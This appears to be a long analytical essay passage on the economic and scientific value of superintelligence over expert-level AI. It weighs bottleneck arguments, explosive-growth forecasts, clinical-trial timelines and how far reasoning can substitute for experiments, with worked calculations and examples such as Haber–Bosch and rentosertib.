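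A tenfold rise in major discoveries also wouldn't make biology as a whole progress ten times faster unless the rest of the work sped up too. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its present pace, total progress rises 5.5-fold when the two halves simply add up. It rises only 1.8-fold if each advance needs time for both kinds of work, as in Amdahl's formula. Amodei answers that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries, and his virtual biologist would also do much of the routine work.

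In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 AI agents searched a massive DNA database, and that the company's experts don't know what the system does. If Anthropic's account is right, AI can now quickly do the first step, as Mojica did in 2003, of spotting something interesting in sequences that others had already collected. Working out what the system does will still take experiments.

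### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei concludes from the tenfold rate that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The period begins when powerful AI arrives, which he thought in 2024 could happen as early as 2026. He expects that by the end of the period people will be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's disease and most genetic diseases, and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He admits that his method wasn't rigorous, and that it may be hard to tell within the period whether lifespans have doubled.

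Even if he is right about a compressed century, his forecast of a 95% fall in cancer deaths is optimistic. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Some of the past decline also came from people smoking less, which AI in a laboratory would not speed up.

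Clinical trials could still delay progress. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. He expects AI to design drugs with much larger effects, and he thinks about a year from start to finish would be fast enough for his forecast if many drugs were in trials at once. His example is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months. Those trials were quick partly because the vaccines worked so well, but also because so many people were catching Covid that researchers soon had enough cases to compare.

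A footnote in the essay is more relevant to the value of superintelligence than the forecast is. In it, Amodei expects that AI will probably build still better AI, but that this will have less effect than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what smarter systems can do. So although he is optimistic enough about bottlenecks to expect a century of medical progress in a decade, his view of how much further intelligence would add is much closer to the bottleneck argument.

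### Doubts about the limits and doubts about the speed

Readers who expect more from AI objected that this part of the essay gives no argument for why AI should spend five to ten years only slightly above the best humans. They also asked how anyone could be sure the limits would hold when AI would put more thought into a problem than all of civilisation has ever put into anything. These readers are right that Amodei hasn't established how firm the limits are, but the limits may still be firm.

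A better objection uses Amodei's own reasoning. If a few new tools can overcome the complexity of biology, another tool, such as robots that run laboratories, might speed up experiments in general. Amodei could reply that people would first have to build the robots, which also takes time. In another footnote, he says the pace he predicts is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so his estimate isn't purely technical.

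Economists who work with weak-link models mostly expect slower change. Benjamin Jones's model of research does allow a tenfold acceleration if AI takes over enough of the human research tasks. But working ten times as fast for a decade matches a century of human research only if human effort would otherwise have stayed at today's level. In that model, what researchers achieve depends on their cumulative effort. If that effort would have grown by 3% a year, the next century would contain more than 600 years' worth of research at today's level. Fitting it into a decade would take more than 60 times today's effort. Jones's "double bottleneck" across diseases also applies to the forecast about lifespans.

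Ruxandra Teslo, who works on making clinical trials faster and cheaper, disputes the assumption about trials. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he is confusing how often trials succeed with how long they take. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 84% of late-stage trials because tests on rats predict the results unusually well. But those trials follow at least 10,000 people for three to five years, since fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them.

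A reader commenting on her article at Asimov Press objects that nobody would need 15 years of studies for a miracle drug that left every patient perfectly healthy within months. For example, if 2% of untreated patients broke a bone each year and a new drug prevented every fracture, a one-year trial with 500 people in each group would typically find ten fractures in one group and none in the other. That would be convincing evidence of a benefit, though it wouldn't reveal side effects that are rare or take years to appear. One-year trials therefore require drugs dramatically more effective than today's, and a higher success rate alone won't produce such drugs. Teslo doubts that AI can design them without much more data from human patients, which also come from trials.

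### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has kept the forecast and become more confident about the pace of AI. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again expected a century of progress in a decade, and wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. He also recalled suggesting that economic growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible. His original suggestion was more cautious, because the figure was 20% a year for developing countries and he called it a dream scenario. In Charles Jones's fastest simulation, growth reaches 13% in 2040.

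In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (June 2026) wrote that AI's ability to build better AI might "supercharge" growth. The emphasis differs from that of the 2024 footnote, but both could be true if self-improvement brings the gains forward and other limits bind later. He had also become more worried about regulators. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" that process unless governments reform it. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of trials. This partly concedes Teslo's point, since it means better drugs will not shorten the process enough without reform.

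Amodei made his boldest statement in November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade" (Reece, *Disease relics*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first, and that the essay had set a different goal for each disease. The essay predicted only better treatment for heart disease and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. At the usual pace, a drug that enters trials now would reach patients in about 2034, so the new deadline leaves little time for discovery unless trials get much faster. Amodei was more careful after the shares began trading. He said that there were only "early results", and that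 experiments and clinical trials would still take time, though AI could speed them up substantially (Open Magazine, *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, 2026).

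## The view that advanced AI removes the bottlenecks

Amodei expects the limits on AI to loosen over the years. Carl Shulman expects advanced AI to remove most of them, and he thinks explosive growth would follow, with the world economy growing by 30% a year or more. He makes his case in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine objections to such growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and find none of them decisive. Both worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

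Shulman considers Baumol effects the most important objection that economists raise. People who share his view tend to answer it in three ways at once:

- AI that can do every human job leaves no task that only people can do.
- Money and effort move to whatever is scarce.
- A superhuman inventor could find a way to do without the scarce input.

These answers require different levels of intelligence. AI that matched people at every task would leave no tasks that only humans can do. Redirecting money and effort to a scarce input takes no special intelligence unless nobody knows how to produce more of it. Only the answer that relies on superhuman invention gives superintelligence a value that expert-level AI lacks.

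### AI that can do every job

Shulman thinks many objectors assume, without saying so, that AI will be less capable than the scenario supposes. He argues that AI able to learn any human job could also do the marketing, management and entrepreneurship that a company with unlimited research would still need. He has met several economists who rejected explosive growth and turned out to be assuming that AI would fail at many jobs. Some later changed their minds. Trammell and Korinek extend the point to jobs that don't exist yet. People have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that matched all of those abilities could also do any new work people might otherwise move into.

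Pascual Restrepo, an economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, formalizes this answer as a theorem in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, but it can grow without more supplementary work. If AI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work and output grows as fast as computing power. People may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the cost.

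The theorem doesn't include a timeline. It also assumes away physical bottlenecks, because Restrepo counts the energy needed for physical jobs as part of computing power, which is assumed to grow without limit. The argument therefore addresses only human bottlenecks.

The disappointing economic effects of past computing are weak evidence about the effects of full automation, which has never happened. Trammell told Patel that workers still receive about half of the income from making computers and electronics in the US, counting everyone along the supply chain. Shulman estimates that doubling the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects it to at least double revenue once computers can do any job.

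When his interviewer asked whether the returns to greater intelligence might diminish, Shulman replied that his argument mostly requires only AI at the top of the human range. Japan's economy is much bigger than Singapore's because Japan has many more people, and adding AI workers and machines would enlarge an economy in the same way. If he is right, expert-level AI that can also do physical work would be worth an enormous amount, and removing the human bottleneck would not require superintelligence. However, expert-level AI can do most cognitive work but not every job.

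### When a few tasks stay human

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what happens if AI never takes over everything. Suppose people keep a fraction f of all tasks, AI makes the output of the other tasks practically unlimited, and everyone who loses a job moves to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then has 1/f times as many workers, which multiplies total output by 1/f. The abundance of everything else multiplies it by a further (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ)), as in the earlier formula for infinite productivity. Together these give

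Y′/Y = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The table shows how many times today's output this would be. The second column keeps workers in their old tasks, for comparison.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 11 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 16 | 128 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 400 | 36,000 |

Growth of 30% a year for a decade multiplies output by about 14. If a quarter of all tasks stay human, Baumol effects rule out such a decade only when σ is below about 0.47. If a tenth stay human, σ has to be below about 0.12. If a twentieth stay human, Baumol effects can't rule it out at any value of σ, because moving all workers into the remaining human tasks is enough to multiply output by 20. Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would insist on human work for only 5% to 10% of tasks and that σ is about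 0.7, which would multiply output by a thousand or more. They concede that Baumol effects could plausibly prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks stayed human and σ were one third, in which case output would rise by a factor of 8.

So even the low elasticity that Jones and Tonetti prefer allows very large gains, if AI takes over nearly all tasks and people can move between tasks. But the formula doesn't include timing. At σ = 0.3, a 72-fold gain amounts to growth of 30% a year only if it arrives within about 16 years. The formula also puts no limit on AI's output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI never added more than nine times the work people now put into each task, output could rise at most tenfold.

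More copies of expert-level AI could supply that extra work as well as smarter systems could, so the table doesn't favour superintelligence in itself. But at σ = 0.3, automating half of the last tenth of tasks raises output from 27 to 72 times today's level, which adds more output than all the earlier automation combined. If people still did those tasks because they were too hard for expert-level AI, a system that could do them would be worth a great deal.

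The calculation also holds only if displaced workers are as good at the remaining jobs as the people already in them, and an accountant can't simply become an electrician. Shulman answers that people can serve as hands for AI until there are enough robots. The AI can see and hear through a phone and tell the worker what to do. He notes that most wages don't pay for lifting and moving things. Chip manufacturers, for example, struggle to expand quickly partly because new staff take so long to train, and AI instructors could shorten that delay.

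If half of all tasks need a human body and AI automates the rest, moving everyone into the physical tasks would raise output 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3, provided that tools and workplaces kept up. If everyone stayed in their old jobs, the same automation would raise output by only about 35%. Expert-level AI would be enough for the larger gain. The main weakness of this argument is dexterity, because spoken instructions don't give workers the manual skill of a welder or a surgeon. Shulman also accepts that, without robots, this expansion would end once every worker was doing physical work.

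His historical example is farming. About 40% of American workers were farmers around 1900, and under 2% are today, according to Fortune (2026). Further progress in farming now adds little to the economy, as Baumol's model predicts, yet people are far richer than they were. The example is good evidence that a shrinking share doesn't mean a small total gain, but weaker evidence about what automating one part of the economy can do. At σ = 0.3, completely automating farming in 1900 and moving every farmer into other work would have roughly doubled output. American incomes have risen about tenfold since then, mostly because other work became more productive too.

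### Money and effort move to what is scarce

In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about whether markets will remove the remaining bottlenecks. Besiroglu argues, as Coey does, that investors and researchers will target them. Clancy replies that investors and researchers did so in the past too, and growth didn't speed up.

Besiroglu argues that AI could break with the pattern of past automation. Engineers had to invent each earlier machine, which took over only a small piece of production and required firms to make expensive changes around it. AI that could do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once, and its supply would grow with investment in chips. This argument is persuasive for tasks that need labour, but less so for building permits, because spending more on a scarce permit mostly raises its price.

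He also proposes a test for whether a resource limits growth. The resource must be vital to the economy, have no possible substitute even with very advanced technology, and be impossible to increase about tenfold even with a huge effort. Expert-level AI could supply much of that effort. If a mine or a chip factory expands slowly because it lacks engineers, a million more engineers of ordinary ability would help. Superintelligence matters when known methods can't raise supply, or when experts have looked for a substitute and failed to find one.

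Clancy doubts that any single obstacle would stop explosive growth. He worries about "a billion little bottlenecks", such as crops that need a season to grow, jobs that nobody has recorded in a form AI can learn from, licences, and customers who want a human. Besiroglu's test can't settle this, because it examines one resource at a time. But many competent workers can handle a long list of small, separate problems better than one brilliant worker can, so if AI can remove these obstacles at all, expert-level AI would be enough for many of them.

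No amount of intelligence would remove some of the bottlenecks Clancy describes. When two companies fight over a patent, or two parties over an election, better AI on one side offsets better AI on the other. In 2023 he put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20% if AI can do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. They used a slightly lower threshold for explosive growth, about 20% a year sustained for a decade.

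### Inventing a way around the scarce input

The history of fertiliser shows how an invention can make a scarce input unnecessary. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within a few decades. Crops need nitrogen, and much of the nitrogen in fertiliser came from nitrate deposits in Chile. Spending more on mining could extract the nitrate faster, but the deposits would run out sooner. Air is 78% nitrogen, but in a form that most plants can't use.

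In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air combines with hydrogen to form ammonia at high pressure and temperature with the right catalyst. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process. They ran thousands of tests to find a cheap catalyst, and they redesigned the reactor because hydrogen made its steel walls brittle. Their first full plant opened in 1913. Fertiliser made by the Haber–Bosch process now helps feed about half of the world's people. The process uses a lot of energy, so it didn't remove scarcity altogether, but the energy supply was much easier to expand than Chile's nitrate deposits.

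This is the best kind of evidence against assuming that smarter AI leaves scarce inputs as they are. But human experts solved the problem, so it is not yet evidence for the value of superintelligence. Chemists had also found two other ways to capture nitrogen from the air by then, though both used more energy. A large group of expert-level AI systems would probably have found one of the three, and they too would have had to test catalysts and build reactors.

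The extra value of superintelligence lies in problems that experts have long failed to solve. For example, some soil bacteria capture nitrogen from the air at ordinary temperature and pressure, so we know the chemistry is possible. Chemists have tried for decades to imitate them cheaply enough to replace Haber's process, and biologists have tried to give cereals the same ability. A superintelligence might work out how to copy the bacteria's chemistry on an industrial scale, but it is hard to say in advance whether the missing part is an insight or years of laboratory work.

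Shulman expects superhuman skill to help at every stage of production, because each AI worker would understand its own technology and all the others in the supply chain. He thinks such a system might be worth 4, 8 or 16 times as much as a typical person with a graduate degree. Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman intelligence among their open questions. Their rough intuition, which they admit could be naive, is that a brain twice as large would be four times as valuable. Two ordinary brains would be only twice as valuable as one, so on this guess a larger mind would be a better investment than two copies, as long as it cost less than twice as much as the pair. If doubling a brain's size raised its value by only half, copies would be the better investment.

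They also suggest that one unknown affects nearly all the bottlenecks, namely how good a great many human-level or superhuman minds would be at solving problems in general. Minds that could get around one obstacle could probably get around others. This is a plausible reason to expect the bottlenecks to persist or be overcome together, but it doesn't separate the effect of greater intelligence from the effect of having more minds.

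### Broad automation or research as the source of value

If the special value of superintelligence lies in invention, it matters how much economic growth comes from research. Erdil and Matthew Barnett later argued, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that research contributes less than people think. Output per hour in the US grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They credit private and public research with 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth. Investment in more equipment and buildings per worker accounts for about half, and the rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job. They estimate that increasing all labour by 1% raises output about five times as much as increasing research by 1%.

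They also expect research to be among the harder jobs to automate fully. An occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work like preparing tissue samples or directing studies. They think that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most ordinary jobs.

The estimate that research accounts for a fifth of growth is probably too low, because firms would add equipment more slowly if equipment never improved. In standard growth models, better technology leads to more investment. Counting the investment that research makes worthwhile raises research's share of growth to about a third. Output also leaves out much of what people hope research will bring, such as longer lives.

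Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from theory. In almost all the models they review, automating production greatly speeds up growth, because machines can then build more machines. Automating research alone may not speed it up much. Under a common estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. It could still bring a temporary burst of progress, which could hasten the automation of production.

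If Epoch AI is right, most of AI's economic value is available at the expert level, since driving a van or processing an insurance claim rarely requires genius. But these figures measure what human research has contributed, so we can't use them to estimate what research beyond human ability would be worth. Superintelligence might add only a small percentage to the gains from broad automation, but that could still be a huge amount because those gains would be so large.

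### What economists say in reply

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all human jobs.

| Objection | Likelihood | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | The gains give governments strong reasons to allow it |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Output has room to grow about a hundredfold |
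| Automation is slow | Unlikely | Even at a steady pace, the last tasks bring rapid growth |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Growing numbers of AI workers could be enough |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors have been small |
| People prefer human-made goods | Very unlikely | The preference would have to cover a large share of tasks |
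| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None could replace labour in general |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still far from them |

The chance that at least one of several unlikely obstacles blocks explosive growth can be substantial, even if the obstacles tend to occur together. Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability that advanced AI would bring explosive growth this century at about one half.

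Economists most often reply that this case assumes full, or nearly full, automation. Shulman is right that they sometimes refuse to consider that scenario at all, but the case depends heavily on the assumption. In a simple model that Clancy describes, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year while research gets 1% harder, and growth stays at 2% indefinitely. Growth speeds up only if automation is much faster or extends to every task.

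The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) adds that the growth models are fragile even with full automation. If doubling all machines and AI workers yields slightly less than double the output, growth in the simplest model eventually fades. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that new ideas can make up the difference, and that output then needs to rise by only about 0.68% for each 1% increase in machines and AI workers. The foundation reasonably doubts that research would stay as productive as it has been historically with so many AI researchers. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, however, growth exceeds 30% a year without any new ideas. This model assumes that output doubles when its inputs double, that an AI worker needs about $15,000 of computing hardware, excluding the cost of robots, and that people save a fifth of their income.

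### Services that people want from people

Some services may stay human because customers care who provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In one of his experiments, people bid for art prints. Learning that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by 21% if AI had. He also cites research finding that rising incomes explain over three quarters of past shifts in spending between sectors. If richer people want more human service, the relational sector's share of the economy will grow.

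Trammell accepts that such services will exist but doubts they will dominate. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian of the distant past predicting the effects of automation. That person might expect people to get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell says either outcome is possible this time. Imas agrees that the data don't exist yet, and he wants economists to measure the premium customers would pay to keep a person in each job.

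Shulman argues that even in childcare, people could stop paying extra for a human. A capable robot nanny would be available day and night and would never lose patience. If incomes were fairly equal, parents would also have to work about an hour for every hour of human care they bought, and few would look after someone else's child all day to buy worse care for their own. This argument is convincing for services that people buy mainly for the result, but much less so for a concert or a religious service, which people attend mainly for the person performing or leading it.

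He adds that if a sector grew from 1% to 99% of the economy because everything else had become so plentiful, people would already be at least a hundred times better off. The weak-link formula supports this at σ = 0.5, even if nobody moves into the small sector. But at σ = 0.3, people would be only about seven times better off.

Greater intelligence may win over customers who prefer a human but also care about quality, though it does little for those who simply want a human. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. They might well refuse an AI doctor that was only as good as their family doctor. In medicine, and perhaps teaching, AI beyond the expert level could therefore shrink a bottleneck that expert-level AI would leave in place.

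### Land and materials

Moving workers into a scarce task can relieve the shortage there, but it can't increase the supply of land. If land and raw materials earn 5% of income and everything else becomes unlimited, the rise in output depends on σ, which measures how easily other inputs can substitute for natural resources. Output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, 20-fold at σ = 0.5 and about 1,100-fold at σ = 0.7.

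Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and their share is not clearly rising. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people can extract more with enough energy. If σ is 1, which Trammell and Korinek treat as a reasonable middle case, full automation could raise long-run growth more than tenfold even with a 5% share for land.

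Erdil and Besiroglu see room for roughly a hundredfold expansion because buildings and other development cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. At 30% a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than 18 years. Explosive growth could therefore begin well before land ran out, but it could not last long unless the land needed per unit of output fell. Making fertiliser from the air was an invention of this kind. Superintelligence could be very valuable for finding others, even after expert-level AI had automated every job.

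Shulman acknowledges that adding workers can't always save time. For example, nine women can't have one baby in a month, and some essential industrial process might be just as hard to speed up. He has looked for one that would stop fast growth and has not found a good candidate, although he grants that nobody can rush a study that follows human brains for 80 years.

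## Whether thinking can replace experiments

In science, much of the extra value of superintelligence over expert-level AI depends on whether it could manage with fewer experiments. Even people who expect a great deal from AI accept that a new drug or catalyst has to work outside a computer, but they disagree with sceptics about how many tests a much smarter mind would need to find one. It might learn from ten experiments what takes people a thousand, or it might need the same thousand and only plan them faster and read the results sooner. Expert-level AI can already plan quickly, and cutting planning from a day to a minute hardly changes a project whose experiments take years.

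### What an observation can reveal

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that thinking could replace experiments. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a code, one binary digit per second. After a month and a half the message stops at about four million digits, less data than a phone photo. By the time the next message comes ten years later, one of the physicists' two leading theories is that the digits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The second message supports this theory, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

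Yudkowsky concludes that people, Einstein included, learn only a tiny fraction of what their observations could teach them. He writes that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that a yes-or-no observation can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So n observations can single out one of at most 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, about a thousand for ten and a million for twenty. A webcam frame contains millions of digits, so under this limit alone, a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount from a few frames.

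titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replies that some facts aren't in the data at all. According to Newton, apples attract each other. But in ten seconds, two apples half a metre apart would each move only a few atoms' width, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A webcam can't record the attraction, so nobody can work it out from the video. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts. General relativity is even harder to detect. One of its first successes was to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also reveals that the article's own pictures of an apple and a field of grass are computer graphics, and that the software behind them contains no relativity.

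titotal is right about the apple. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, but a hypothesis is of little use to an engineer who can't tell it from many others that fit equally well. His broader point survives better, because a real superintelligence would start with everything people have ever measured. Urbain Le Verrier reported Mercury's discrepancy in 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915 without any new measurement of the planet. For 56 years, astronomers had the observation and lacked the theory. The theory then had to pass a new test, and astronomers waited until the eclipse of 1919 to photograph stars near the sun and check whether its gravity bent their light as predicted. A superintelligence might have found the theory decades earlier, but it too would have needed an eclipse.

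Calculation can sometimes replace measurement. Physicists have known the basic equations for atoms since the 1920s, and in principle these could be used to compute what a drug does to a cell, but the calculation is far too large to carry out. An exact description of n interacting particles, each with only two possible states, can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them against experiments. A superintelligence could probably find much better approximations, but it would still need some measurements to learn where they fail.

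### Fewer tests and fewer rounds

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Mixing the compounds doesn't affect how they work, so a mixture kills the bacterium whenever it contains the right one. There are several ways to find that compound.

| Method | Tests | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Test one compound after another | about 500 on average | about 500 |
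| Test every compound separately, all at once | 1,000 | 1 |
| Test half of the remaining compounds each week | 10 | 10 |
| Test ten overlapping mixtures, all at once | 10 | 1 |

The last method numbers the compounds in binary. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results are then the binary digits of the right compound's number.

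Testing well-chosen mixtures of the compounds cuts the number of tests from 1,000 to 10, and running them side by side cuts the time from ten weeks to one. But no design gives an answer in less than a week. Without further information about the compounds, nine tests could not guarantee success, since nine yes-or-no answers distinguish only 512 cases. Medical laboratories have known about testing mixtures since the 1940s, so expert-level AI would know the method too. Superintelligence could reduce the number of tests further by using existing knowledge of chemistry to narrow the list. If it could rule out all but 16 compounds, it would need only four tests, though they would still take a week.

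In much of science, people can't plan the next experiment until they see the result of the last one. A project that needs R rounds of experiments, each lasting time d, takes at least R × d, however many AI systems and laboratories work on it. More copies of an expert-level AI can fill each round with more tests. A smarter system could also reduce the number of rounds by correctly predicting results that people would have had to wait for. The tenfold rise in discoveries that Amodei predicts relies mainly on running more projects in parallel.

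### A drug that takes twelve years

Drug development involves both kinds of delay. Suppose discovery takes 4 years, from choosing a target in the body to having a molecule ready to test in people, and trials and regulatory review take another 8. If AI made discovery instantaneous, a drug would reach patients after 8 years instead of 12, making the process only 1.5 times as fast. Expert-level AI that cut discovery to one year would bring the total down to 9 years. Superintelligence could then save at most one more year, making the process about 12% faster.

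Real trials tend to take longer than this. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated averages for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Average years | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly a test of safety | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2, a first test of whether the drug works | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3, a larger test of benefits and harms | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% |

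Drug trials and review take a total of 10.5 years, so instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. About 8% of drugs pass every stage of trials and review.

Choosing better drugs to test could achieve more. If AI raised the overall success rate from 10% to 50%, a hundred drugs entering trials would yield 50 medicines instead of 10, but the trials would take just as long. If trials and review took 8 years, the first additional medicines would reach patients 8 years after AI started choosing the candidates.

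A success rate of 50% would require an average pass rate of 84% across the four stages. Phase 2 has by far the most room for improvement, and a perfect record there would by itself raise the overall rate from 8% to 27%. Many drugs fail at this stage because the disease doesn't respond, even though the drug does what the chemists intended. By the end of 2023, drugs that AI had helped to discover were passing nearly nine in ten Phase 1 trials but only about four in ten Phase 2 trials. Only about ten of these drugs had finished Phase 2, so the second figure could easily change. Still, the gap suggests that AI was better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones would help patients. A superintelligence could do much better if the causes of a disease are already somewhere in the existing data, as Mercury's discrepancy was. If nobody has measured them, it would face the same problem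 as with the apples.

Very effective drugs also need fewer patients. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the average benefit divided by the typical variation (the standard deviation) between patients. A drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while one with a d of 0.8 needs about 25. Researchers can recruit 50 people much faster than 800, but they still need a year to find out how patients are doing after a year.

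One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein to block and design the molecule, and went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that in the Phase 2 trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. Fewer than 20 people took that dose, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

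The next step is an ordinary Phase 3 trial, in which about 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said at the launch that the drug would be the first of its kind if it beat standard treatment and changed the course of the disease. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Approval would then come about eight years after the first trials in people. If a superintelligence had designed the same molecule in an afternoon, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner. It could have saved more time by designing a drug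 with a benefit large enough to show in a shorter trial.

### Mathematics and laboratory science

If experiments hold science back, AI should advance fastest in fields that don't need them, and so far it has. The most famous result is Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI has also been solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems each month, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, which adds that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. Mathematics fits this pattern because a computer can check a formal proof without lab work or clinical trials.

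Developers train AI partly by rewarding correct answers, and computers can mark mathematical answers by the million. So AI may have become better at mathematics than at biology because it has had far more practice with reliable marking. If so, slow experiments hold biology back both when researchers test ideas and when developers train AI. A system that reasoned about biology as well as today's AI reasons about mathematics might need fewer experiments than current results suggest.

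Protein design offers some evidence that thinking can replace experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 15 targets and succeeded with 14 in tests by two outside laboratories. As recently as 2022, a leading computer method for designing binders involved testing tens of thousands of designs per target. Better design has therefore replaced a lot of testing, although other specialised AI tools had already brought the numbers down. The laboratories still had to make the proteins and measure whether they stuck, and a binder has to do much more than stick before it becomes a medicine. In another task, Claude analysed a laboratory's raw chemical data in about 20 minutes and got a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. This saved time on the analysis,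 but the laboratory still had to run the experiment.

The CRISPR-like enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is a more ambitious case. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as an early result from a new laboratory that will test Claude's hypotheses. Anthropic's researchers asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. One agent noticed a series of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

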